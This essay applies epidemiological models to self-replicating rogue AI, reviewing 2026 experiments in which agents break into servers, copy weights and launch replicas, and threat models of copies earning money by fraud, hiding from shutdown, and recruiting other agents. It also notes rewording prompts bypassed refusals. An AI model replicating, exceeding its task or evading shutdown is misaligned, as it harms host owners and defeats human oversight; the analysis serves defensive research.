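# Epidemic containment and eradication as models for responding to self-replicating rogue AI

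## What it means to treat rogue AI copies as a population

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside the control of anyone entitled to run it. If it can also start similar systems on other machines, switching one off does not end the problem. Defenders then face a population of running copies, which grows when new ones start and shrinks when old ones stop. Epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread and how to stop them, has long dealt with such populations, and computer security has done so since the first worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network. *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that replicating AI is near, and adds that the threat is less novel than it seems. Whether the older methods would work depends first on what replicates and how one counts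 it.

News reports use the word "rogue" more loosely. In October 2026 Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* described a fleet of AI agents (programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with software tools) on a cloud platform of the Chinese firm Tencent. While trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use, the agents probed protected systems of a map service. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who found the fleet, roughly defines rogue behaviour as an agent acting outside the bounds of its task. The zoo agents were rogue by that definition, but they were hardly a replicating population. Tencent traced them to evaluations of other firms' models on its own platform, and Mint's account doesn't describe any agent starting another.

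*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes four types. Two had already happened when Sourbut wrote on 9 October 2026, namely breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment. The other two, full escape and insider infiltration, were still hypothetical. A lasting population beyond its makers' reach would require a full escape, so the incidents of 2026 are evidence only about the early steps.

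*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) distinguishes people deliberately releasing a replicating agent from an agent replicating on its own initiative. The distinction matters for blame and prevention, but it makes little difference to the count of copies. It also matters less to the response once copies are running on machines whose owners never agreed to it, just as a hospital treats an outbreak the same way whether the germ came from an animal or a laboratory.

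### What a copy needs

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. Here, a copy is one running member of the rogue population, and a host is a machine or account on which a copy runs or could run. A copy needs a host with enough memory and processing power, and a model to do its thinking, either on the host or over the internet. It also needs money or stolen access to obtain both, and a network connection, at least to reach the next host.

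The hardware is the demanding part. Air and colleagues worked with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The largest, from the Qwen family, has a weight file of about 119 GB and ran on two H100 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Renting the pair costs 5 to 8 dollars an hour. Two smaller Qwen models ran on a single older A100, which rents for 1 to 2 dollars an hour.

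*RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, deploying them on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access to those computers while evading human control (persistence). AISI concludes that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that passes all of them separately may still fail to combine them.

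### Three kinds of replicator

A weight replicator carries its own weights to each new host. In one experiment by Air and colleagues, an open-weight model broke into a deliberately vulnerable server, copied over its weights, its prompt and its harness (the program that lets a model issue commands and keep working), and launched a new instance there to attack the next machine. The transfer is large, but once it is complete the copy needs no outside service. In an earlier demonstration, described in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) also had a system transfer its full weights. They point out that such a system survives even on a local network with no outside connection. Weight replicators have a shortage of hosts, however, since few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs.

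An API-dependent replicator copies only its instruction files, not the model weights, and sends requests to a provider's model through an API. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became popular in early 2026, the files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 KB. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte, twenty million times as much. Almost any cheap server can therefore host a copy of the replicator. But every copy depends on an account with a provider, and a provider that recognises the pattern can cut off all the copies using its model on the same day. Those copies survive only if they can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model.

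The remaining kind installs a different model as a substitute for itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run on their developers' computers and have no access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues gave them Qwen weights to install on the machines the models broke into. The offspring is probably weaker than its parent. If it replicates, it installs Qwen again, so from then on the line consists of ordinary weight replicators. A closed model can therefore start a population that it does not belong to, and keeping its weights secret does not prevent this.

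These kinds can mix. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm for an isolated test network that installs an open-weight model on every machine it captures that has a GPU. On weaker machines, down to small internet-connected devices, it installs only the agent program, which sends its queries to one of the captured GPU machines. The weaker machines behave like API-dependent replicators whose provider is another infected host, so no company can refuse them service.

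### METR's threat model

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had been thinking about replication since 2023. According to Pan and colleagues, its notion of "autonomous replication and adaptation" concerned whether a single agent could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new difficulties. The agent did not have to steal its own weights, and one of the tasks was simply to write a new agent that used OpenAI's API.

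In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, the first full statement of the population view. In its scenario, capable models start running outside their developers' control because a developer releases the weights, someone steals them, or a model copies them out itself. The agents earn money, honestly or by fraud, and spend it on computing power for more copies. As their number grows, authorities try to shut them down, and the copies hide across many sites. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

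METR examined these steps and found no decisive barrier to the process. Email fraud already brings in a lot of money. Rogue copies might avoid compute sellers' identity checks by using shell companies or gaming graphics cards. They could probably hide most of their sites by using known anonymity tools competently.

METR's finding that no single step poses a decisive barrier does not imply that copies would start faster than defenders removed them, as growth requires. METR also left open whether rogue agents would ever become an important threat, since many separate claims would all have to hold. Its case rested on estimates and expert judgement because it predates the replication experiments of 2026. The agents in those experiments broke into their hosts, whereas the agents METR considered would mostly buy them, and a defence against one route, such as patching servers, may do nothing about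 the other.

### Disease terms and their equivalents

Most of the vocabulary of epidemiology carries over to computing, with some slack.

| Term | Equivalent for rogue AI | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | A host on which a copy runs | One host can run several copies, and a large model can occupy several hosts |
| Susceptible | A host that a copy could enter or rent, and that could run it | The set differs for each kind of replicator |
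| Immune | A host that copies cannot enter or use | A patch closes one way in and may leave others |
| Recovered | A host that is free of copies and back under its owner's control | Recovery gives no immunity if the old flaw is still there |
| Transmission | The start of a working copy on a new host | A payment or a stolen key can do it without any break-in |
| Incubation | The time from entry to the first signs a defender could notice | The copy may begin to spread before or after that point |

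Immunity is the loosest of these. WannaCry, the worm that encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, exploited a flaw for which a patch had existed for months, and patched machines were safe from it. The worm that Guan and colleagues built works out an attack for each target as it spreads, so a patch removes one path but the worm can look for another. A host is therefore immune only to a particular replicator at a particular time.

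In medicine, the incubation period is the time from infection to symptoms, and the latent period is the time from infection to becoming infectious. If the latent period is shorter, the disease can spread before symptoms appear, which makes it much harder to contain. For a weight replicator, the latent period is roughly the time it takes to transfer the file, start the model and launch the agent. The incubation period depends as much on the defender as on the copy, because a large file transfer is a symptom only if someone is monitoring the network for it.

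### What to count

In an epidemic, the obvious thing to count is people. AI could be counted by machines, files, processes or accounts, which give different totals. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a population, for a mathematical model of population growth, as a set of active AI systems. Each member is a "unit", which consists of the model, tools, memory and computing budget needed to set up further units. A system joins the population when it begins to take part and can contribute to later attempts to add more.

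This definition settles most of the awkward cases. A stored weight file is not a unit because it does nothing until it is run, so copying it to a hundred storage accounts does not increase the population. A dormant copy, which is installed but not running, does not count until it starts running. Responders still have to find both, since either could start a new outbreak, but they belong on a separate list. A controller with many subagents counts as one unit when the whole acts as one system. Similarly, a large model split across several machines, none of which could run it alone, is one unit on several hosts.

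Suppose a security team searches a company's network and finds a GPU server running a model and an agent with five subagents. Six small devices each run their own agent, which queries the server's model. A storage machine holds a weight file, and a laptop holds an installed agent that will not start until next month. The population is seven, made up of the server's agent and the six on the devices, although nine machines carry something hostile and twelve agent processes are running. If the six only execute commands from the server's agent and cannot mount attempts of their own, everything acts as one system and the population is one.

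The way copies are counted matters because the central quantity in epidemic control is the reproduction number R, the average number of new copies that one copy starts before its removal. A population whose R stays below 1 shrinks. A team that counts files will see explosive growth where there may be none. A team that counts machines will miss that the six devices rely on one server for their reasoning, so seizing that server disables all seven copies unless the devices can reach another GPU host. Devices infected by the worm that Guan and colleagues built often could, because each captured GPU machine became another source of reasoning.

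The definition also covers growth by recruitment, which the word "replication" does not suggest. Crawley and Tanaka list four ways a population can gain a unit: using stolen API credentials, deploying an open-weight model on acquired hardware, moving closed weights out and running them, or recruiting an AI system that is already running. Their example of recruitment is the attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in which agents in OpenAI's infrastructure coordinated through a message board they had made. Recruitment is in one respect the closest parallel to infection, since it converts something that already exists, while launching a new instance is more like a birth. Because systems can be recruited, the susceptible population may include other people's AI systems as well as their computers.

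### Three outcomes

Units also leave the population when they run out of computing budget or lose access to a machine or an account, or when a defender finds them and shuts them down. The population grows, holds steady or shrinks depending on the balance of gains and losses.

A population dies out when its last running copy stops and no stored file or dormant installation ever starts again. The second condition is harder to verify, because a dormant population looks the same from outside as an extinct one.

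Under containment, copies still exist or keep reappearing, but continuing effort keeps them few in number or confined to a limited set of hosts. If that effort lapses, the population can grow again.

Permanence means that a population of copies persists indefinitely despite the response. Epidemiologists call a disease that persists this way endemic. The population need not be large, and a permanent population of a few hundred copies might do less harm than a brief outbreak of a million.

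The fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* depicts a rogue population that becomes permanent. About 100,000 rogue instances are running by November 2026 and a million by early 2027, on the way to a "saturation" level at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. Governments in the story cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centres, so they target the most harmful first. These numbers are the scenario's forecasts, and events have fallen behind them. A month before the first date, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical. The saturation level is the more useful part of the story, because a population that stops growing still persists, and it is permanent if defenders cannot reduce it.

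## The reproduction number and the condition for dying out

A rogue population shrinks while its reproduction number R stays below 1. R is the product of three quantities:

R = contacts per day × chance of success per contact × days until removal

A contact is an attempt to start a copy on a particular host. It succeeds only if it produces a running copy that can make its own attempts, so a break-in that ends with a crashed model is a failure. Removal is anything that stops a copy, such as a defender shutting it down or its server rental expiring. A copy that attacks ten servers a day, succeeds against 2% of them and runs for five days starts one new copy on average (10 × 0.02 × 5), so R = 1. Halving any one of these numbers halves R, so defenders can work on whichever is easiest to change. For example, they can patch servers to lower the success rate or monitor networks more closely to shorten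 the time copies run.

Crawley and Tanaka build their population model from the same parts. In its basic version, each unit makes one attempt per interval, which succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ new units on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its units per interval. An average unit therefore lasts 1/μ intervals, so R is κq/μ. One success can provide several hosts, as when a stolen cloud account pays for ten servers. If κ is 10 and half the units disappear in each interval, any success rate above 5% produces growth. If κ is smaller than μ, the population shrinks even when every attempt succeeds. In this version the threshold is the same for ten copies as for ten thousand, but that changes once copies collaborate.

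### The threshold at R = 1

The condition for dying out follows from the simplest epidemic model that allows reinfection:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − dI

Here I is the share of suitable hosts that run a copy, and dI/dt is the speed at which that share changes. The letter b is the number of new copies that one copy would start per day if all other hosts were free, which is contacts per day times success per contact. An attempt on a host that already runs a copy adds nothing, so b is multiplied by the free share, 1 − I. In the last term, d is the removal rate, the share of running copies that stop each day (the d in dI/dt is only calculus notation). If d is 0.1, the average copy lasts 1/d, or ten days. A host that loses its copy becomes free again and can catch another. Epidemiologists call this an SIS model, for susceptible, infected, susceptible.

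At the start of an outbreak, I is close to zero and 1 − I is close to 1, so the equation reduces to dI/dt = (b − d)I. The infected share grows exponentially if b is larger than d and shrinks exponentially if b is smaller. The condition for growth, b > d, is equivalent to b/d > 1. Since 1/d is the average survival time, b/d is contacts times success times survival, which is R0. If R0 is below 1, the population shrinks from any starting size, because crowding can only reduce the number of new copies. If R0 is above 1, the population grows until crowding stops it, which in this model happens at an infected share of 1 − 1/R0.

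If b is 0.3 and d is 0.1 per day, R0 is 3 and the population at first grows by about 20% a day. If defenders raise d to 0.4, R falls to 0.75 and the population shrinks by about 10% a day, halving each week. Copies still start new copies during the decline, but too few to replace the losses. Defenders can therefore succeed without blocking every attempt to replicate or finding every copy at once.

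The closer R is to 1, the more copies a dying population produces before it disappears, so a response that only just brings R below 1 leaves many copies to clean up. Each starting copy leads to an average of R copies in the next generation, R² in the one after, and so on, for a total of 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R), including the starting copy. That total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9, and 100 when R is 0.99.

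The same arithmetic applies to agents that start other agents with permission. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) models this as a branching process, in which each member has a random number of offspring. In this model, the outcome depends on the share of spawning requests that the controlling software approves. If each agent makes five requests, the chain grows on average once the approval rate exceeds 20%. According to Takashita, refusals are insufficient above that rate, and only a fixed budget of activations contains the chain. Takashita considers refusals unnecessary below it, which is too relaxed near the threshold, because at an approval rate of 18%, R is 0.9 and one initial agent still produces a chain of ten agents on average, counting itself.

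### Kephart and White's model of computer viruses

In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the reinfection model to computer viruses, which then spread mainly on diskettes. Serazzi and Zanero's *Computer Virus Propagation Models* calls this the first complete application of mathematical models to computer virus spread. At the time, people exchanged programs in nearly closed groups, and software flowed from dealers and distributors to users but seldom back. Most epidemic models did not fit these conditions, because they assumed that an infected individual was equally likely to infect any other and that infection passed equally well in both directions. Kephart and White therefore placed the model on a random network of one-way links. They found that when each machine has fewer links, an infection spreads more slowly and is less likely to become an epidemic.

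Whether a virus dies out depends partly on how many links each machine has. *Virus Spread in Networks* (Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij, 2009) restates the model for a network in which every machine has the same number of neighbours, k. If infection crosses each link at a rate β, then b = βk and R0 = βk/d. A virus that crosses each link once in 100 days on average, and survives for 20 days on each machine, has an R0 of 0.8 if machines have four neighbours and 2 if they have ten.

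White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, later published simulations of infection among 100 machines, above and below the threshold. When b was five times d, the infection rose and then levelled off. When b was 10% below d, it reached a few machines and died out. Even above the threshold, a virus could still die out early by chance. Growth above the threshold could also be much slower than exponential, even roughly linear, where people shared software only locally, because an infected group soon runs out of uninfected neighbours.

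For six years, IBM recorded virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies. Thousands of viruses for the DOS operating system existed by 1995, but fewer than 10% of them had ever appeared in an incident on these PCs, and ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents in the latest year. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the rarity of most viruses partly to their being below the threshold. The data fit that explanation but don't prove it, because a virus known only from researchers' collections may never have had a real chance to spread.

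The decline of the Brain virus is better evidence that conditions can push a replicator below the threshold. Brain, which appeared in 1987, infected only diskettes and became active when someone started a PC from one. As PCs with hard disks replaced older machines, people rarely started from a diskette and then kept working, so Brain lost most of its chances to spread. IBM saw it several times between mid-1988 and mid-1990 and only once in the following years. White and colleagues attributed the decline to the new hardware. They found that anti-virus software worked well inside organisations but had not caused the major worldwide changes in which viruses were common.

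A large clean-up can have a much less lasting effect. In early 1992 news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on huge numbers of PCs on 6 March, and people around the world searched their machines and removed many infections of all kinds within days. But the search left b unchanged and raised d only briefly, so White and colleagues expected the viruses to recover. Reported incidents did rise again later, though in a complicated pattern. A single sweep against rogue AI copies would likewise reduce their number, but R would return to its old value when the sweep ended.

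The threshold is also less sharp in reality than in the equation. Van Mieghem and colleagues point out that in a finite network, an infection that spreads and clears at random must eventually die out, because at some point all machines will happen to be clean at once and nothing can restart it. Well above the threshold, though, this takes so long that in practice the infection persists.

Others doubted that the internet had a useful threshold below which a virus would die out. In 2001 Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani argued that a virus could spread widely even at very low levels of infection. According to the American Physical Society's *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly*, they considered computer viruses all but impossible to eliminate because one server can pass a virus to many computers at once. Alun Lloyd, who had studied the same question, objected in eWeek's *Under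 the Microscope* that in their model a machine could catch the virus again and go on spreading it. Van Mieghem and colleagues found that a threshold does exist, but that it depends on the structure of the whole network, through the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which machines are linked. This eigenvalue is never smaller than the average number of links per machine. An R0 calculated from the average machine can therefore be too low, and an infection may persist where the simple formula predicts extinction.

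Lloyd's objection also matters for AI copies, because what happens after removal depends on how the owner cleans the machine. The Code Red worm of 2001 existed only in a machine's memory, so restarting the machine removed it. The machine could then be reinfected unless the owner installed the patch, which protected it from the worm permanently. Serazzi and Zanero consider a model with permanent recovery more realistic wherever a patch is available. The choice of model doesn't affect the threshold early in an outbreak, when almost all hosts are still uninfected. It matters later because permanent recovery gradually reduces the number of hosts the replicator can infect.

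### Growth and generation time

R contains no unit of time. An R of 2 means that each generation is twice as large as the one before, and a generation may last a minute or a month. The generation time, T, is the average time between the start of a copy and the start of the copies it makes. If every generation takes exactly T, the population multiplies by R^(t/T) over a time t, and it doubles every T × ln 2 / ln R. A low R can then go with very fast growth:

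| R | Generation time | Doubling time | Time from one copy to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 hour | 3.8 hours | 38 hours |
| 2 | 1 day | 1 day | 10 days |
| 4 | 1 week | 3.5 days | 5 weeks |

Assuming that all generations take the same time is a simplification. In the reinfection model, copies make attempts from their first moment and may stop at any time. The average generation time T is 1/d, and the early growth rate, b − d, equals (R − 1)/T. With an R of 2 and a T of one day, the population doubles in about 17 hours instead of 24, because the earliest offspring start reproducing before the others exist. Estimates of R from observed growth therefore depend on how generation times are modeled. If a population has an average generation time of one day and doubles every 17 hours, its R is 2 under the reinfection model but about 2.7 if all generations take the same time.

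Some worms have spread too fast for any human response. Serazzi and Zanero report that Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, and that Slammer, a worm of January 2003, doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. If hardly anyone removed the worms at that stage, b can be calculated from the doubling time, and R falls below 1 only if the average infected machine goes offline within 1/b, which is the doubling time divided by ln 2. That limit is about 53 minutes for Code Red and 12 seconds for Slammer. Slammer left almost no time for containment, but a patch had been available for six months, which was ample time to prevent the outbreak.

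Even when R is modest, a response can fail because it starts too late. If R is 1.5 and a generation takes six hours, preventing slightly more than a third of new copies would reverse the growth. But if defenders need five days to agree on a plan, twenty generations pass and each original copy becomes about 3,300. The fraction of copies removed each day may also fall. A team that can clean 100 machines a day removes half of a population of 200 each day, but only 3% of a population of 3,300. The reinfection model has no such limit because its d is constant, and Crawley and Tanaka likewise assume a constant loss fraction. With a fixed number of responders, R rises as the population grows, so a response that would have worked on the first day may fail if it starts on the fifth.

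For weight replicators, the transfer time of the model file sets a minimum generation time. The 119 GB Qwen file that Air and colleagues used takes about 16 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The instruction files of an API-dependent replicator, at about 50 KB, transfer in well under a second. Both kinds also need time to find a host and get into it, and experiments have begun to measure how much.

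### A reproduction number for copies that rent compute

A copy that rents its hosts needs money more than it needs vulnerable servers. Its reproduction number is the number of new copies it can pay for in its lifetime:

R = (daily income − daily running cost) × days of survival ÷ cost of starting a copy

In an example with invented figures, a copy earns $30 a day, costs $20 a day to run and survives for 20 days, and starting another copy costs $100. The copy saves $10 a day, or $200 in all, which pays for two new copies, so R = 2. If defenders cut survival to 10 days, R falls to 1 and the population stops growing. If they halve its income instead, the copy loses $5 a day, so it can't pay for new copies and stops when its reserves run out, even if no defender finds it.

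The levers differ in how far defenders have to move them. Starting from an R of 2 and changing one figure at a time:

| Lever | Value at which R = 1 | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily income | $25 | down 17% |
| Daily running cost | $25 | up 25% |
| Survival | 10 days | down 50% |
| Start-up cost | $200 | up 100% |

R is most sensitive to income and running cost because the copy's surplus is the small difference between them. Defenders lose that advantage when the copy earns well. At $200 a day and the same costs, R is 36, and income would have to fall by almost 88% to bring it down to 1. Fraud controls and higher compute prices therefore work best against copies that earn barely more than they cost to run.

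Real rents are mostly higher than the invented $20. At the hourly prices Air and colleagues gave, a single A100 costs $24 to $48 a day, and the pair of H100s for their largest model costs $120 to $192. A copy of that model would have to earn more than $120 a day before it could save anything. A rogue copy's earnings are far less certain than its rent, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether this R would be above or below 1.

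The formula overestimates R if removal also wipes out a copy's savings. At $10 a day, the copy needs ten days to save for its first offspring. Suppose it faces a constant risk of removal, survives for 20 days on average, and loses any unspent money when defenders shut it down. It has a 61% chance of reaching day 10, a 37% chance of reaching day 20, and so on for each further offspring. These chances add up to an R of 1.54, whereas the formula gives 2. Copies could avoid the loss by pooling their money, but a shared account would give investigators a single target whose seizure would hurt all of them. The need to save also slows growth, since no copy in the example has offspring before its tenth day. This leaves defenders far more time than a worm would.

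A copy can spread by breaking into hosts or by renting them, and R counts the new copies from both routes. If an average copy starts 0.7 new copies by break-in and another 0.6 by renting, R is 1.3 and the population grows, although neither route would sustain it alone. Defenders who measure only one route could conclude that the population is dying out when it isn't. A copy on a captured server also pays no rent, so it can spend everything it earns on renting more hosts.

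### How many hosts must be immune

Defenders can also bring R below 1 by making hosts immune before copies reach them. If a share v of suitable hosts is immune, the same share of otherwise successful attempts fails, and R falls from R0 to R0(1 − v). R is below 1 when v exceeds 1 − 1/R0. With an R0 of 4, this threshold is 75%, at which each copy starts an average of one new copy instead of four. Above the threshold, unprotected hosts benefit too, because the population dies out before it reaches most of them, an effect epidemiologists call herd immunity. Only hosts that the replicator could otherwise use count toward v. If a weight replicator needs large GPUs, patching a million office laptops does not change v.

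Patches are often imperfect. Let E be the share of otherwise successful attempts that a patch stops, so that E is 1 for complete protection and 0 for none. R then becomes R0(1 − vE), and the share of hosts that need the patch is

v = (1 − 1/R0) / E

The required share rises quickly as protection weakens:

| R0 | E = 1 | E = 0.9 | E = 0.75 | E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 67% | 100% |
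| 4 | 75% | 83% | 100% | impossible |
| 10 | 90% | 100% | impossible | impossible |

If R0 is 4 and E is 0.75, every host needs the patch. If E is any lower, even full coverage is not enough. At an E of 0.7, for example, R would still be 1.2 with every host patched, so defenders would also have to lower R0 by other means. If they halved the average survival time, for instance, R0 would fall from 4 to 2, and the same patch would be enough at a coverage of about 71%.

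Even a perfect patch helps only where people install it. Code Red exploited a single vulnerability, and patched machines were immune. The worm infected about 359,000 hosts in July 2001, stopped spreading on a date written into its code, and became active again on 1 August, when it peaked at 275,000 hosts. Serazzi and Zanero think that patching during the ten-day gap probably explains the lower number. If patching explains the whole difference, owners had protected less than a quarter of the machines in that time.

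An attacker that can switch to another weakness lowers E itself. Suppose that a server has three independent weaknesses and that an agent has a 40% chance of exploiting each. Its chance of getting in through at least one of them is 78% (1 − 0.6³). A patch that completely closes one weakness reduces that chance to 64% (1 − 0.6²). Successful break-ins fall by 18%, so E is 0.18. The same patch would have an E of 1 against a worm that can exploit only the weakness it closes. To judge a patch against an adaptive worm, such as the one that Guan and colleagues built, defenders need to know what other ways in remain.

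Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose that a patch reduces the chance of success from 10% to 1% per attempt, which gives an E of 0.9 for a single try. A copy that tries 50 times on each host gets into nearly all the unpatched hosts and about 40% of the patched ones, so E for the whole series is only about 0.6. With an R0 of 4, even patching every host would then not bring the reproduction number below 1. However, a copy that makes 50 attempts on each host reaches fewer hosts in the same time, and limits on repeated attempts slow it further.

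## What replication experiments have measured

Experiments have mostly measured one of the three factors in the reproduction number (R), the chance that an attempt succeeds. Some have also timed how long a new copy takes to start. The main experiments of 2026 had no defenders finding and removing copies, and the researchers decided how many targets each copy would meet. Estimating R for real networks therefore requires assumptions about removal and the number of targets.

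### From copying on request to breaking in

The earliest tests didn't require the model to do the hardest steps, which are finding a host machine and breaking into it. In early 2025, SoylentNews reported on an unreviewed paper from Fudan University in China, whose researchers instructed two open-weight models to clone themselves. In ten trials, a Llama model from Meta produced a working replica 50% of the time and a Qwen model from Alibaba 90%. Pan and colleagues later reached 70% with a smaller Qwen model, which they gave direct access to the target machine. A model with that access can skip the earlier steps, so these rates cover only the last part of transmission.

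RepliBench tested more of the steps, but separately, using 86 tasks in 20 families. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded on many components of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families when it had ten tries at each task. That allowance is generous, because a model that completes a task on only 7% of single tries will complete it at least once in ten tries about half the time. UK AISI reports that the models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves on it and to keep access.

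In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps. They gave an agent one prompt and the address of a server whose web application had one planted weakness, which gave access to the machine's login details. The rates below exclude runs in which the agent refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Took full control of the server | Produced a working replica |
|---|---|---|---|
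| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 64% | 19% (9 of 47) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 58% | 33% (16 of 48) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 100% | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 97% | 81% (29 of 36) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 96% | 0% (0 of 47) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 94% | 33% (12 of 36) |

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the commentator Casanova-Mazet said the new part of the result was the rise within a year from 6% to 81% for Claude and from 0% to 33% for GPT. The table shows that the older models already broke in nearly every time, but then failed to move the weights or start the model. The newer models improved at installation, the same step that had held models back in RepliBench. Because the target was so easy, break-in rates had almost no room to rise, so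 the experiment doesn't show whether newer models would do better against a hard one.

The headline rates exclude refusals. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their rates drop to 7% and 15%. Although a copy that still refuses its instructions won't try to replicate, the higher figures are the better guide for a worm that somebody releases on purpose. Air and colleagues found that rewording the prompt got around many refusals, and further training can remove them from an open-weight model.

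A replica counted as working once it answered requests, even if it couldn't attack, but R includes only replicas that can attack. In a variant where the agent also had to launch the next attacker, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs, or 6%. With so few runs, the gap between 6% and 19% could be due to chance.

In the main series, later generations succeeded less often than the first. The success rate fell to 9% when a replica attacked a second server and to 6% at a third, though each server had a different weakness. If every copy had one try at those rates, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. The researchers completed all three by saving successful replicas and restarting from them hundreds of times.

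They also ran a chain without such help, in which Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. It used a different weakness at each step and had no human intervention after the first prompt. This is good evidence that a copy of a copy can still reproduce, but one completed chain doesn't show how often that happens.

### Spread through a network

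In a chain, each copy has one successor. Guan and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Toronto, gave their worm room to branch. They released one agent into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines built to resemble an office, and repeated this 15 times for seven days each. On average the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4, over about five generations. (The paper puts the share of the network that the worm took over at 73.8%, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure fits the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm correctly identified.)

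The 15 runs contained 954 attempts. The worm identified the weakness in 785 of them, gained control in 346, and started a copy in 306, or 32% of all attempts. Guan and colleagues report that exploitation succeeded in 44% of all attempts, but 346 is 44% of the 785 attempts in which the worm identified the weakness and 36% of all 954. Faulty attack code caused two thirds of the failed exploits. In those cases the worm had chosen a suitable method but made mistakes, such as a misplaced quotation mark, that a better model would presumably make less often.

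Installation succeeded in 88% of cases, a far higher rate than most models achieved in Palisade's tests. However, Guan and colleagues had supplied ready-made tools for packaging and launching the agent, after finding that the model made frequent errors without them. The worm also had much less to install in the main runs, because every copy used a language model running on a shared pool of the researchers' own GPUs. When the team separately tested installing a language model on machines with real GPUs, 22 of 32 attempts succeeded.

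The main runs therefore measured the spread of a small agent program that had reliable access to a language model for its reasoning. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the measured times may be too short, because a queue of requests could slow a worm that started with only one GPU machine.

### Copies on cheap devices

Air's replicas and the worm's reasoning both ran on powerful GPUs, which few machines have. In a report of 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, asked whether household devices could replace these GPUs. *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, describes three tests.

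In the first, the team linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a single 26-billion-parameter Gemma model across them. They produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take 43 minutes, and an agent that has to plan, write code and read error messages needs many thousands.

In the second test, on unfamiliar hardware, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters set up a running model on eight of nine types of machine, from small developer boards to servers. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the report, gives set-up times on weak devices of 28 to 51 hours for a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours for a larger one.

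For the third test, the team built a network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, each with a debugging interface that required no password. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread an agent to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each device. None of the other open-weight models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. As Tom's Hardware points out, Anthropic has not shown a small model replicating itself across consumer hardware.

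The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the replicator it expects would have "no centralized point to shut off". The replicator Anthropic tested did have such a point, because every step depended on the GLM-5.2 server.

Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, told Bonifacic that the break-in was trivial and that the network was only emulated. He also considers "self-replicating" somewhat of a misnomer for a model split across several devices. The Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices that disrupted much of the internet in 2016, already ran on many kinds of hardware, but people had to adapt it to each one. Bailey thinks that AI could do that adaptation, but that Anthropic did not demonstrate this convincingly.

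According to volny.centrum.cz, some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with this interface open, and a botnet called Kimwolf exploited devices of this kind. Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* puts Kimwolf's size at more than 2 million devices. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps that owners often cannot patch such devices and can only replace them. A test without defences may therefore be fairly close to real conditions for such devices.

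Anthropic estimates that a fleet as large as Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, or one per 15 devices. Their combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100 GPUs. Renting that many would cost $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues paid, so what an attacker would gain from the fleet is mainly hosts that are hard to shut down.

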